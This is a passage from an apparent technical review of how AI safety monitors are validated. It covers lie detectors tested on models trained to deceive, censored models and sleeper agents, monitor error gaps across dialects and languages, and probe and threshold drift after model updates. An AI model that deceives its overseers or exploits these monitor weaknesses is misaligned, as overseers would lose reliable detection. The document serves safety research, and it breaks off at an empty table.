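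This is better evidence of belief than most earlier model organisms offered, but Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in it. To show that a model is lying, researchers must already be able to detect the lie. They used the chain of thought for this and discarded transcripts in which it showed no clear sign of the belief, so the test favours detectors that read the chain of thought. A language model that did so had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate) of 0.82. The other three detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65, far below their results on lies that models were prompted to tell.

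The researchers also used a prompt to make an ordinary Qwen model keep the same secret about gender. A probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this prompted model, so its low score on the trained models was probably due to their training. The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions was at chance even on the prompted model, so it seems unsuited to this kind of lie, whether prompted or trained.

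### Natural examples

Agents offer firmer evidence of deception than chatbots because their actions can contradict their claims. *AgentDecept* (2026) labels an agent's report as deceptive only if the record of its actions shows that the report materially misled the user. Failing a task doesn't count as deception on its own, nor does relying on a corrupted tool result that the model had no reason to doubt. Auditors can check these labels against the record, but by design the labels don't indicate whether the agent intended to mislead.

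Politically censored models may be the best natural examples so far. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied openly available models from Chinese developers. Qwen3 models often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally gave correct ones, which suggests they knew the facts. Adding examples to the prompt or fine-tuning the models on general honesty data also produced more truthful answers.

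Models trained to censor certain topics are a good test for detectors of statements that a model knows are false. Nobody trained these models for research on lying, and researchers can check their answers against known facts. They are weaker examples of strategic deception, because their false answers may be a conditioned response to the censored topics. A correct answer at one time also does not prove that the model held the same belief when it gave a false answer at another.

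Test examples could also come from real incidents. Von Klinski and colleagues cite an August 2026 incident report from the AI Security Institute as a case of AI manipulating real people to advance its objectives. But a labelled dataset would need more than a few incidents, as well as comparable honest cases. Labelling ordinary transcripts is possible but expensive. According to *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, checking one transcript from a coding agent in detail could cost thousands of dollars.

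Research from 2026 does not seem to have produced natural examples of strategic deception with reliable labels. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence for strategic deception as "weakly plausible". Most of the studies it covers prompted or strongly guided the deception, and it finds that none adequately distinguished strategic reasoning from learned patterns of conversation. Experts also disagree about individual cases. Shi and colleagues list the insider-trading test and "sleeper agents" (models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears) as documented examples of strategic deception, but Smith and colleagues question both.

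### Validation without understanding

Detectors trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but nobody can test it without strategic examples. A developer will want strong evidence before pausing a deployment because of a probe's score. It is also unclear whether strategic deception has a consistent internal signature. In an earlier essay, *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith consider how descriptions such as "deceptive" relate to the mechanisms inside a model. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a chess program that often uses a particular tactic but may have no component that represents it, because each move comes from a separate search.

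Developers can train a probe without understanding how the model works, but Boxo argues in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* that this only postpones the work of understanding it until they have to validate the probe. To label the test data, they may need to know what is happening inside the model or gather extensive evidence from its behaviour. If they prompt the model to lie, the probe may detect traces of the prompt, as Kumar's probes probably did. If they train the model to lie, they have to show that it lies for the intended reason.

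An auditor who wants to know whether a particular model is deceptive also needs scores from many benign models. Suppose its average probe score is higher than those of m benign models. If it were also benign, and comparable to the others, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the probability of its coming first would be

1 / (m + 1)

Reducing this to 5% takes 19 benign models, and reducing it to 1% takes 99. More transcripts from the same models would not substitute for more models, because the uncertainty is about how much benign models differ from one another.

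Models can differ a lot in how often they falsely confess to hidden behaviours. Cooney and colleagues asked three models about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, depending on the behaviour, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models. These rates come from the models' own statements, but probe scores may vary in a similar way. Boxo warns that models trained by different methods may also write replies of different lengths and styles, which makes their scores harder to compare.

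One respondent to Boxo's post defends using probes without fully understanding the model, arguing that a developer who uses a probe only to block the riskiest actions does not need to prove that the model is deceptive. The respondent concedes that deploying tools tested only on model organisms is "scary", but says it probably reduces risk. They add that auditors would still need behavioural evidence even with mechanistic research, partly because researchers still interpret a model's internal features by looking at which texts activate them. Boxo also supports using probes to detect jailbreaks, where the text is enough to decide the label.

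Someone who works on lie detection commented on *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that progress has been slow for the reasons the paper gives, but remains optimistic. Cooney and colleagues think a detector could still be useful as one of several tools in an audit, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than lying specifically. They think current methods are far from being able to establish with 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

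## Languages, dialects, user groups and local rules

Even when the labels are right, a single error rate can hide large differences between groups of users. If 95% of a monitor's harmless traffic comes from a majority with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and the other 5% comes from a smaller group with a rate of 4%, the overall false positive rate is about 0.7%.

| | Harmless conversations | False positive rate | False alarms |
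|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 950,000 | 0.5% | 4,750 |
| Smaller group | 50,000 | 4% | 2,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.675% | 6,750 |

The overall rate of 0.675% is close to the majority's, but the smaller group receives about 30% of the false alarms. Overall recall can hide a difference between groups in the same way. If recall were 90% for the majority and 50% for the smaller group, and the smaller group sent 5% of the positive cases, overall recall would still be 88%.

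A modest shift in scores can cause such a difference. If both groups' scores on harmless inputs are normally distributed with the same spread, the smaller group's mean needs to be only 0.83 standard deviations higher.

### Dialects

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), by Sap, Card and colleagues, reports a well-known early case, which Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) summarise in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. In widely used datasets of toxic posts, features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels. Classifiers trained on this data learned the pattern, and tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled "offensive". Part of the bias came from the annotators, who called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect. A subgroup test can miss this kind of bias, because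 a classifier that repeats the annotators' mistakes appears correct if the same annotators label the test data.

Newer filters also treat dialects differently. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested two research filters, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and OpenAI's moderation service on text prompts that request images. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 toxic and 2,400 benign prompts in five dialects of English. The moderation service's false positive rate stayed below 0.3% in every dialect. All figures in the table are percentages.

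| English | NSFW-T, false positives | NSFW-T, missed | LatentGuard, false positives | LatentGuard, missed | OpenAI, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 28.4 | 3.8 | 62.7 | 70.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 23.9 | 2.8 | 54.8 | 71.8 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3 | 25.9 | 8.6 | 58.1 | 71.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 30.6 | 1.3 | 65.4 | 70.2 |
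| Jamaican | 8.0 | 26.8 | 6.5 | 58.3 | 74.6 |

On African American English, both research filters had more false positives and missed fewer toxic prompts, as they would if the dialect raised every score and the threshold stayed the same. On Chicano English, NSFW-T's false positives nearly tripled while its misses fell by less than five points, so it probably also got worse at ranking toxic prompts above harmless ones. OpenAI's service instead missed slightly more toxic prompts in most dialects. Its miss rate was also 7.7 points higher in Bavarian than in standard German, and 2.5 points higher in Egyptian than in standard Arabic.

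Unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain NSFW-T's false alarms. Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard prompts until an embedding model (which turns a text into a vector) placed them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. These errors changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by at most 0.4 points.

The rewrites are a weaker part of the study because no native speakers checked them. The benign Chicano English prompts had an average similarity of 0.61 to their originals, compared with 0.56 between different prompts from the same category. Kim and colleagues translated the rewrites back into standard English and found almost no change in content or toxicity, but changes in content could still explain part of the 28-point rise in false positives.

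They also tried adding dialects to the training data. When they fine-tuned a classifier only on standard English, its false positive rates on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When dialects made up 1% of the training data, the gap shrank to 0.1 points. However, in both the training and test data, the toxic prompts came from one collection and the benign prompts from another, so the classifier could have reached its accuracy of over 99.9% by telling the collections apart.

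### Guard models and judges across languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested three guard models on detecting hate speech in eleven languages, using cases that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless cases resemble hate speech. Some, for example, quote a hateful remark to condemn it. The hateful cases contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. In each language, each guard judged 138 to 145 hateful cases and at least 418 harmless ones. The table shows the results for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and for PolyGuard, which was trained in 17 languages.

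| Language | Qwen3Guard, false positives | Qwen3Guard, missed | PolyGuard, false positives | PolyGuard, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

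Results for Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese were similar to those for the other European languages. Both guards missed more hate speech in Hindi than in any other language, but Hindi would have looked like the best-served language if Sabadin and colleagues had reported only false positives.

A larger model did not help every language. Between the smallest Qwen3Guard and the eight-billion-parameter version, AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi, while the average over the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The Arabic and Hindi cases were readable, since individual native speakers had a balanced accuracy of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

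Sabadin and colleagues also say that PolyGuard flags too much harmless Arabic content and misses too much that is harmful. The evidence that it misses harmful content is good, but their own statistical test found no significant difference between languages in PolyGuard's false positive rates.

A single threshold can cause opposite errors in different languages, as it did with an older kind of toxicity classifier. The classifier's typical score on harmless cases was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of hateful cases in French and 25% in Portuguese, but it flagged 42% of harmless cases in French and 58% in Portuguese.

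These false positive rates are much higher than an operator should expect on ordinary traffic, because the harmless cases deliberately resemble harmful ones. The guards' developers also built them to judge requests to a language model, not social media posts. All three researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, which develops detectors of the kind they recommend, although they did not test its products.

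Other studies cover more ordinary prompts but often leave out one of the two error rates. *Bielik Guard* (2026) presents a guard model for Polish and reports that multilingual competitors wrongly flagged 16% to 17% of Polish user prompts, even by their own definitions of harm. It gives no miss rate because annotators labelled only the texts that at least one classifier had flagged. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents separate models for English and ten South Asian languages. They classified 83.6% to 86.4% of user prompts correctly, so the gap between languages can be small when each has its own training data. But the reported recall equals accuracy in every row, as it does when a program averages recall over safe and unsafe prompts in proportion to their numbers, so readers can't tell what share of unsafe prompts each model missed.

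Some developers now report both false positives and misses. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists them by language, and its training data are meant to stop the model from treating non-Latin script as a sign of harm. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, highlights low false positive rates only for guards with a recall of at least 50%, because a guard that flagged almost nothing would otherwise look best.

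There is less evidence on prompted judges. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) compared a judge with human annotators and concluded that it was a promising baseline but that people still had to check subtle cases. *IndicSafe* (2026) reviewed 400 safety labels on model replies in South Asian languages and found 33 unsafe replies labelled safe (8.25% of the 400) and 15 harmless ones labelled unsafe (3.75%). Calculating a miss rate and a false positive rate would require the total numbers of unsafe and harmless replies.

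### Probes across languages

Researchers have tested probes in several languages, mostly by AUC, but little or no work seems to cover dialects. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, took a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in ten widely used languages and applied it to 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, but harmful prompts scored lower in languages with little text online, such as Swahili and Burmese. A threshold chosen on the ten widely used languages can therefore miss harmful prompts in those languages. Resetting the threshold with one or two labelled examples of each class from the new language often improved F1.

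Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that the harmless prompts in that study were too easy. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. The harmless prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions in the easy condition and 250 XSTest prompts that resemble the 200 harmful ones in the hard condition. The table gives the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B.

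| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse, gave similar results. The two studies are compatible because a new threshold can correct for a shift in all the scores but can't separate classes whose scores overlap.

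Poor translation explains at most part of the drop. Translation quality, measured by translating each prompt back into English, was similar for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The choice of layer may matter more. Balani and Panda used the layer that performed best on English data in each condition, layer 13 for easy prompts and layer 23 for look-alikes, and the later layer may transfer less well between languages. The test prompts were translations of the probe's own training prompts, so AUC could be even lower on unfamiliar requests. Balani and Panda also report no false positive or miss rates at a fixed threshold.

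*Qwen-Scope* (2026) found that sparse autoencoder features that detected toxic text in English worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic.

### User groups and places

Groups of users differ in more than language. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied 192 shifts in English prompts from WildChat: 64 between periods, 56 between groups of users and 72 between places. They grouped users by how early each had started using the chatbot and how many prompts each sent per day.

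Seegmiller and Preum tested models that answer users, not classifiers that monitor those models. They fine-tuned three open models on one group's prompts and replies, tested them on another group's prompts, and compared each with a model fine-tuned on that second group's data. GPT-4o judged which reply was better.

| Shift | Model from the other group lost | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 44% | 37% |
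| User group | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 88% | 1% |

The paper reports an average loss of 73%, which is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in quality. The rows are not fully comparable, because the competing model's training data for a later period also included earlier prompts, while the user groups and places did not overlap. The models started from the same weights and had the same amount of training data, so the one-sided results for groups and places are surprising and need replication.

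The study still gives monitor developers a reason to test by user group, because the groups' prompts differed. Frequent users, for example, often reused the same template. If a monitor wrongly flags one of these templates, a single user can trigger hundreds of false alarms. But the results don't show how much a monitor's error rates would change between groups.

### Different rules for the same text

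Groups of users may also have different rules. A nurse and a schoolchild could send the same question about the lethal dose of a painkiller, and a hospital's policy might allow it while a school's forbids it. In this case of concept shift, a guard model that reads only the question gives both messages the same score, so no single threshold can be right in both places. Separate thresholds wouldn't work either, because the two policies may disagree on only some questions.

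One solution is to include the policy in the guard's input. Because the correct label then depends on both the text and the policy, a new policy is an unfamiliar input rather than a change in the correct label for the same input. Newer guard models such as Shieldstral work this way, but a model that accepts a policy may not follow it, as Llama Guard's results with Bluesky's rules showed.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark unrelated to the PolyGuard model, to measure how guards perform under different rules. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policies in eight domains, then had language models write texts that broke each rule and similar texts that complied. The table gives recall and F1 for three of the 19 guards they tested, one of which is a prompted GPT-4o.

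| Domain | Llama Guard 4, recall | F1 | Granite Guardian 3B, recall | F1 | GPT-4o, recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messaging | 55% | 0.62 | 82% | 0.71 | 78% | 0.77 |
| EU data protection | 3% | 0.06 | 88% | 0.78 | 74% | 0.75 |
| Finance | 61% | 0.59 | 86% | 0.90 | 76% | 0.86 |
| Law | 66% | 0.57 | 74% | 0.80 | 56% | 0.71 |
| Code generation | 29% | 0.39 | 55% | 0.64 | 33% | 0.49 |
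| Cybersecurity | 76% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.85 | 90% | 0.84 |

Llama Guard 4 found three quarters of the cybersecurity violations but almost none of the data protection violations, which suggests that its definition of harm barely covers data protection. In law, its recall was 66%, but it must also have flagged many permitted texts, because its F1 was below 0.67. A classifier that flagged every text would score 0.67, since half the texts comply with the rules.

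The domains differ in vocabulary and difficulty as well as in rules, so the table does not isolate concept shift. A cleaner test would give a guard the same text under two policies that require different labels for it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

An average over categories can hide the same kind of problem as an average over users. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 rose from 0.29 for the first Llama Guard to 0.61 for the fourth. But F1 on hate speech fell from 0.78 for the third version to 0.73 for the fourth, so a platform mainly concerned with hate speech might not benefit from that upgrade.

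Comparisons of guards also depend on whose definition is used to label the data. *Bielik Guard* judges each guard by that guard's own definition, which measures how well it does what its developers intended. An operator who has to enforce a particular policy needs labels based on that policy, even if those labels put some guards at a disadvantage.

### What a subgroup test needs

The number of labelled cases limits how small a difference between groups a test can detect. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if most groups have an error rate of 10%, about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group with a rate of 20%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 per group. A tester needs this many harmless cases and this many harmful cases in each group, and more if errors are rarer.

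Even if a classifier has the same true error rate for every group, its measured error rates will usually differ by chance. With ten groups of 100 cases each and a true error rate of 10%, the expected gap between the best and worst groups is 9.2 percentage points. With 400 cases each, it is still 4.6 points. To estimate the gap chance would produce in a particular test, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the results between groups and recalculate the gap. Cases written from one template should be kept together in the shuffle, because they tend to succeed or fail together. The hateful cases in the eleven-language test came from only about 20 templates per language, so they were less informative than their number suggests.

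People who know the language or dialect and the local rules should label the data, though even native speakers may disagree. French annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless look-alikes of hate speech as hateful, so a guard's "false positives" on these cases may partly reflect disagreement about the labels. Translating an English test set is not enough, because people don't write like translations and some harms are specific to a place. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) therefore uses culturally adapted prompts as well as literal translations.

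The operator also has to decide which error rate to equalise across groups, because equalising one can make another unequal. Precision depends on prevalence, so if two groups have the same recall and false positive rate but positives are rarer in one of them, an alarm about someone in that group is more likely to be false. To make precision equal, the operator would have to accept different error rates for the two groups.

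Giving each group its own threshold can equalise false positive rates, but the effect on recall depends on how the group's positive cases score. Suppose the majority's recall in the example at the start is 85%. Raising the smaller group's threshold by 0.83 standard deviations would bring its false positive rate down to 0.5%. If the group's positive cases also score 0.83 standard deviations higher than the majority's, its recall falls from 97% to 85%, and both of its error rates match the majority's. If its positive cases score the same as the majority's, its recall falls from 85% to 58%, and its members lose much of the protection the monitor gave them. The operator needs labelled positive cases from the group to tell which will happen.

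Separate thresholds also require the operator to know which group a conversation belongs to. Software can usually identify a language from the text, but dialects are harder, and guessing a user's background from their writing may be unacceptable or illegal. Without separate thresholds, the operator needs a classifier that works for both groups at a single threshold.

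## Changes in the model, the software and the traffic after validation

Validation measures how a classifier performed on one version of the monitored model, run by particular software, with the requests users were sending at the time. All three can change while the classifier stays the same. Probes are the most exposed because their input comes from inside the model. An update that changes how the model writes also changes the input to a guard model that reads its replies. A prompted judge itself changes when its developer replaces the model it runs on.

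### Probes on an updated model

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then applied the probes unchanged to updated versions of the models. Some of the updates were quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. The others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

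| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% of tests | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The loss in performance also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of the personal-information probes but only 8% of tests of the refusal probes. Recall at strict thresholds fell more than AUC did. For harmful requests, the median loss was 0.024 in AUC and 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

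In 42 tests, new probes trained on the updated model's activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the activations still contained the information but the old probes' weights no longer matched it. A developer who has kept the labelled prompts can run them through the updated model and retrain the probe without labelling anything. This doesn't work for a probe that judges replies, because the updated model writes new replies that have no labels yet.

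Duan also repaired probes without any labels. If a(x) is the old model's activation for prompt x and a′(x) the new model's, the developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix A so that

A a′(x) ≈ a(x)

The old probe then scores A a′(x). In a smaller set of tests, this repaired all 111 damaged cases. Duan's criterion was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. But AUC for personal information returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

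Other probes have lost little AUC after much larger model updates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applied probes from four base models to their chat versions and to versions fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model. AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts, although the direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe's score depends only on the activation's component along the probe's weight vector, so changes perpendicular to that vector don't affect the score.

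Token position may explain why Duan found more damage. Duan's probes used the last token of the formatted prompt, which comes after the user's message, whereas the transferred probes averaged over the last eight tokens of the message itself. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared how models recognise AI-written text before and after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. In the two models with public intermediate checkpoints, the effect of post-training from the middle layers onwards came from activations after the text, not from activations on the text. Probes that read the text lost little performance when Laubrock moved them between versions.

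The models' own answers were less stable. Post-training made the models worse on average at telling AI text from human text, but made several models better at judging whether negated statements were true. An operator who uses a prompted judge can't assume that a newer model will do the task better.

### The threshold after an update

After a model update, a probe that still ranks requests well may raise far more false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes for harmful requests to a 1% false positive rate and left the probes and thresholds unchanged through 16 updates of public models. They repeated two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another.

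| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Recall before | Recall after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first post-training stage | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B, base to chat | 2.4 | 42.0% | 54.1% | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
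| Tülu 3 8B, last post-training stage | 0.9 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from 10,100 to 151,200 false alarms per million harmless requests. (The multiplier is higher than the ratio of these two rates because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) Recall also doubled, so a developer who looked only at recall would have thought the update had improved the probe. The later Mistral update nearly eliminated false alarms but halved recall.

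Most of the failures occurred in updates from a base model to a chat model. Shire and Kim don't conclude that these updates are riskier than others, because those tests also used different data and prompt formats. An update can also change more than the weights. Llama 3.1, for example, comes with default prompt text that the older version lacks, and this alone could have changed the scores.

The simplest repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold. In the nine tests for which Shire and Kim report the result, this brought the false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Realigning the activations alone was not enough. The false positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case with one way of fitting the matrix, and in 13 of 27 cases with another. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore reset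 the threshold afterwards. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study in which a new threshold restored the intended rate only if the harmless prompts came from the same population as those in the original validation.

### Rounding in the serving software

Rounding varies with the number of requests a machine processes at once because the software may split its sums differently, and the order of addition affects the rounded result. Khatri compared batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests in the 32-bit number format float32 and the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16. A new batch size changed activations about 2³ = 8 times as much in bfloat16 as in float16, which has three more bits of precision.

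These differences almost never changed the verdict of a probe that read the end of the prompt. Generated text is more sensitive to them. In Khatri's experiments, the model always chose the most probable next token, so when two candidates were almost tied, rounding could change which one it chose. That token then became part of the input for all later tokens. In bfloat16, a new batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token the two runs had diverged for 25% of inputs. In float32, they never diverged.

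Khatri then compared each probe's verdicts on the same inputs in two runs, pooling all the changes of batch size and format.

| Probe reads | All inputs | Same tokens in both runs | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% of verdicts changed | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Khatri separates the two effects because they call for different remedies. When the text matched, the probe was nearly as stable as it was on prompts, so making it more robust would help little. When the text differed, the probe was classifying a different reply, so a different label may have been correct. The operator can avoid the problem by using software whose rounding does not depend on batch size, or by running the finished reply through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe.

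Most of these changes do not show up in accuracy. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points, because the changes from positive to negative and from negative to positive nearly cancelled out. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts item by item. Gemma 3 4B, however, failed completely in float16, because its activations exceeded the format's largest value, 65,504, and became invalid. Khatri had to exclude that configuration.

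Khatri's design can't isolate the effect of hardware, because the two larger models ran on one processor in float32 and another in the 16-bit formats. Shire and Kim made a cleaner comparison by running the same Mistral weights on two kinds of graphics processor. The activations were identical at only one of 17 layers, but the false positive rate stayed within 0.3% of its original value. Their test used a strict threshold and harmful requests, which partly addresses the concern that Khatri's film reviews and spam messages were too easy. Khatri's batches were also small compared with those of a busy service.

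### Watching for drift in the traffic

Rerunning stored prompts can reveal the effects of a new model or new software, but not a change in what users ask. To detect that change, the operator has to compare current traffic with traffic from the validation period. They can compare the inputs (their length, language or topic), the activations or the classifier's scores. Scores are the easiest to compare, since each conversation has only one.

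The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice. For every possible score s, it compares the share of old conversations scoring at most s, F_old(s), with the share of new ones, F_new(s), and takes the largest gap:

D = maxₛ |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

With 1,000 conversations in each set, chance alone produces a gap above about 1.36 × √(2/1,000) = 0.061 only 5% of the time, so the operator can set the alarm limit at 0.061. The table uses the earlier example of harmless conversations with normally distributed scores (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and a threshold of 2.33, which gives 1% false positives. It compares the rise of 0.5 from that example with two other invented changes.

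| Change | D | Drift test | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.20 | Alarm | 3.4% |
| Scores below 0 fall by 0.5 | 0.19 | Alarm | 1.0% |
| 2% of conversations are of a new kind that scores above 2.33 | 0.02 | Usually silent | 3.0% |

The second change triggers the test but alters no verdicts. The third triples the false positive rate, but the test usually misses this because it compares whole distributions and the damage is at one end. With 100,000 conversations in each set, the limit falls to 0.006. The test would then detect the third change, but also many shifts that make no practical difference.

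Shire and Kim found a similar problem with real model updates. They compared ways of detecting whether an update had at least doubled or halved a probe's false positive rate. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on harmless prompts raised an alarm for about 46% of the updates that had done neither. A rule based on falls in AUC caught only 1.9% of those that had. Their own check estimates the false positive rate at the actual threshold, T, from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores of stored harmless prompts:

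estimated rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.3, the estimated rate at a threshold of 2.33 rises from 1% to 3.7%. The check raises an alarm if the estimate at least doubles or halves. It caught 91.8% of the harmful changes and raised no alarm for 89.8% of the others. But it uses no harmful prompts, so it would miss an update that lowered only the scores of attacks.

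Concept shift doesn't show up in any of these measurements. If a company starts forbidding requests it used to allow, the inputs, activations and scores can stay the same while the classifier misses every newly forbidden request. Only labels made under the new policy can reveal this. Labels are also needed after a drift alarm to estimate whether accuracy has fallen.

### A test for changes in behaviour

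An outside auditor without access to a model's activations may want to know whether the model still behaves as it did when it was certified. Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If the model hasn't changed and the auditor runs an independent test every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is about 79%.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test that an auditor can check as often as desired. It works like a series of bets that the model has changed. The auditor sends each prompt to the old and the new model, and a scoring program rates both replies, for instance for toxicity, giving b and b′. A small neural network, φ, trained on the results so far, converts these ratings into a bet. The auditor's imaginary wealth starts at 1, and after each prompt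 the test multiplies it by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference the auditor will accept. The difference is the highest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any setting of the network gives. If the true difference is no larger than ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε) / e^ε, which is never above 1, so wealth is not expected to grow. The chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so to limit false alarms to 5%, the auditor declares a change when wealth reaches 20.

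Suppose φ is 0.2 for a harmless reply and −0.2 for a toxic one. With no tolerance, each prompt multiplies wealth by 1.4 if only the new model's reply is toxic, by 0.6 if only the old model's is, and by 1 otherwise. If only the new model's reply is toxic on 20% of prompts and only the old model's on 5%, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.2 ln 1.4 + 0.05 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.042 per prompt, and wealth reaches 20 after about 72 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.02, it takes about 138 prompts. A real test takes longer because the network first has to learn how to bet.

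Richter and colleagues tried the test on Llama 3 8B and two other models of similar size after fine-tuning had removed their safety training. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected almost 80% of even the smallest changes to Llama, and its false alarm rate on unchanged models stayed below 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama on five sets of unrelated tasks, and the test detected a change in all five with a tolerance equal to the effect of changing the random sampling settings. These models are old by 2026 standards, so the detection rates are mainly of historical interest, but the limit on false alarms does not depend on the model.

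The test needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, and none exists for deception. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test can miss behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. Nor can the test show whether a monitor has become less accurate. For example, if a model becomes more toxic, a monitor that checks its replies will have more toxic replies to detect, but these may be easier or harder to recognise than the earlier ones.

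### When to validate again

Duan recommends validating again after any fine-tuning and running a quick check after quantisation. Together with the other results, this suggests that the response should depend on the type of change.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
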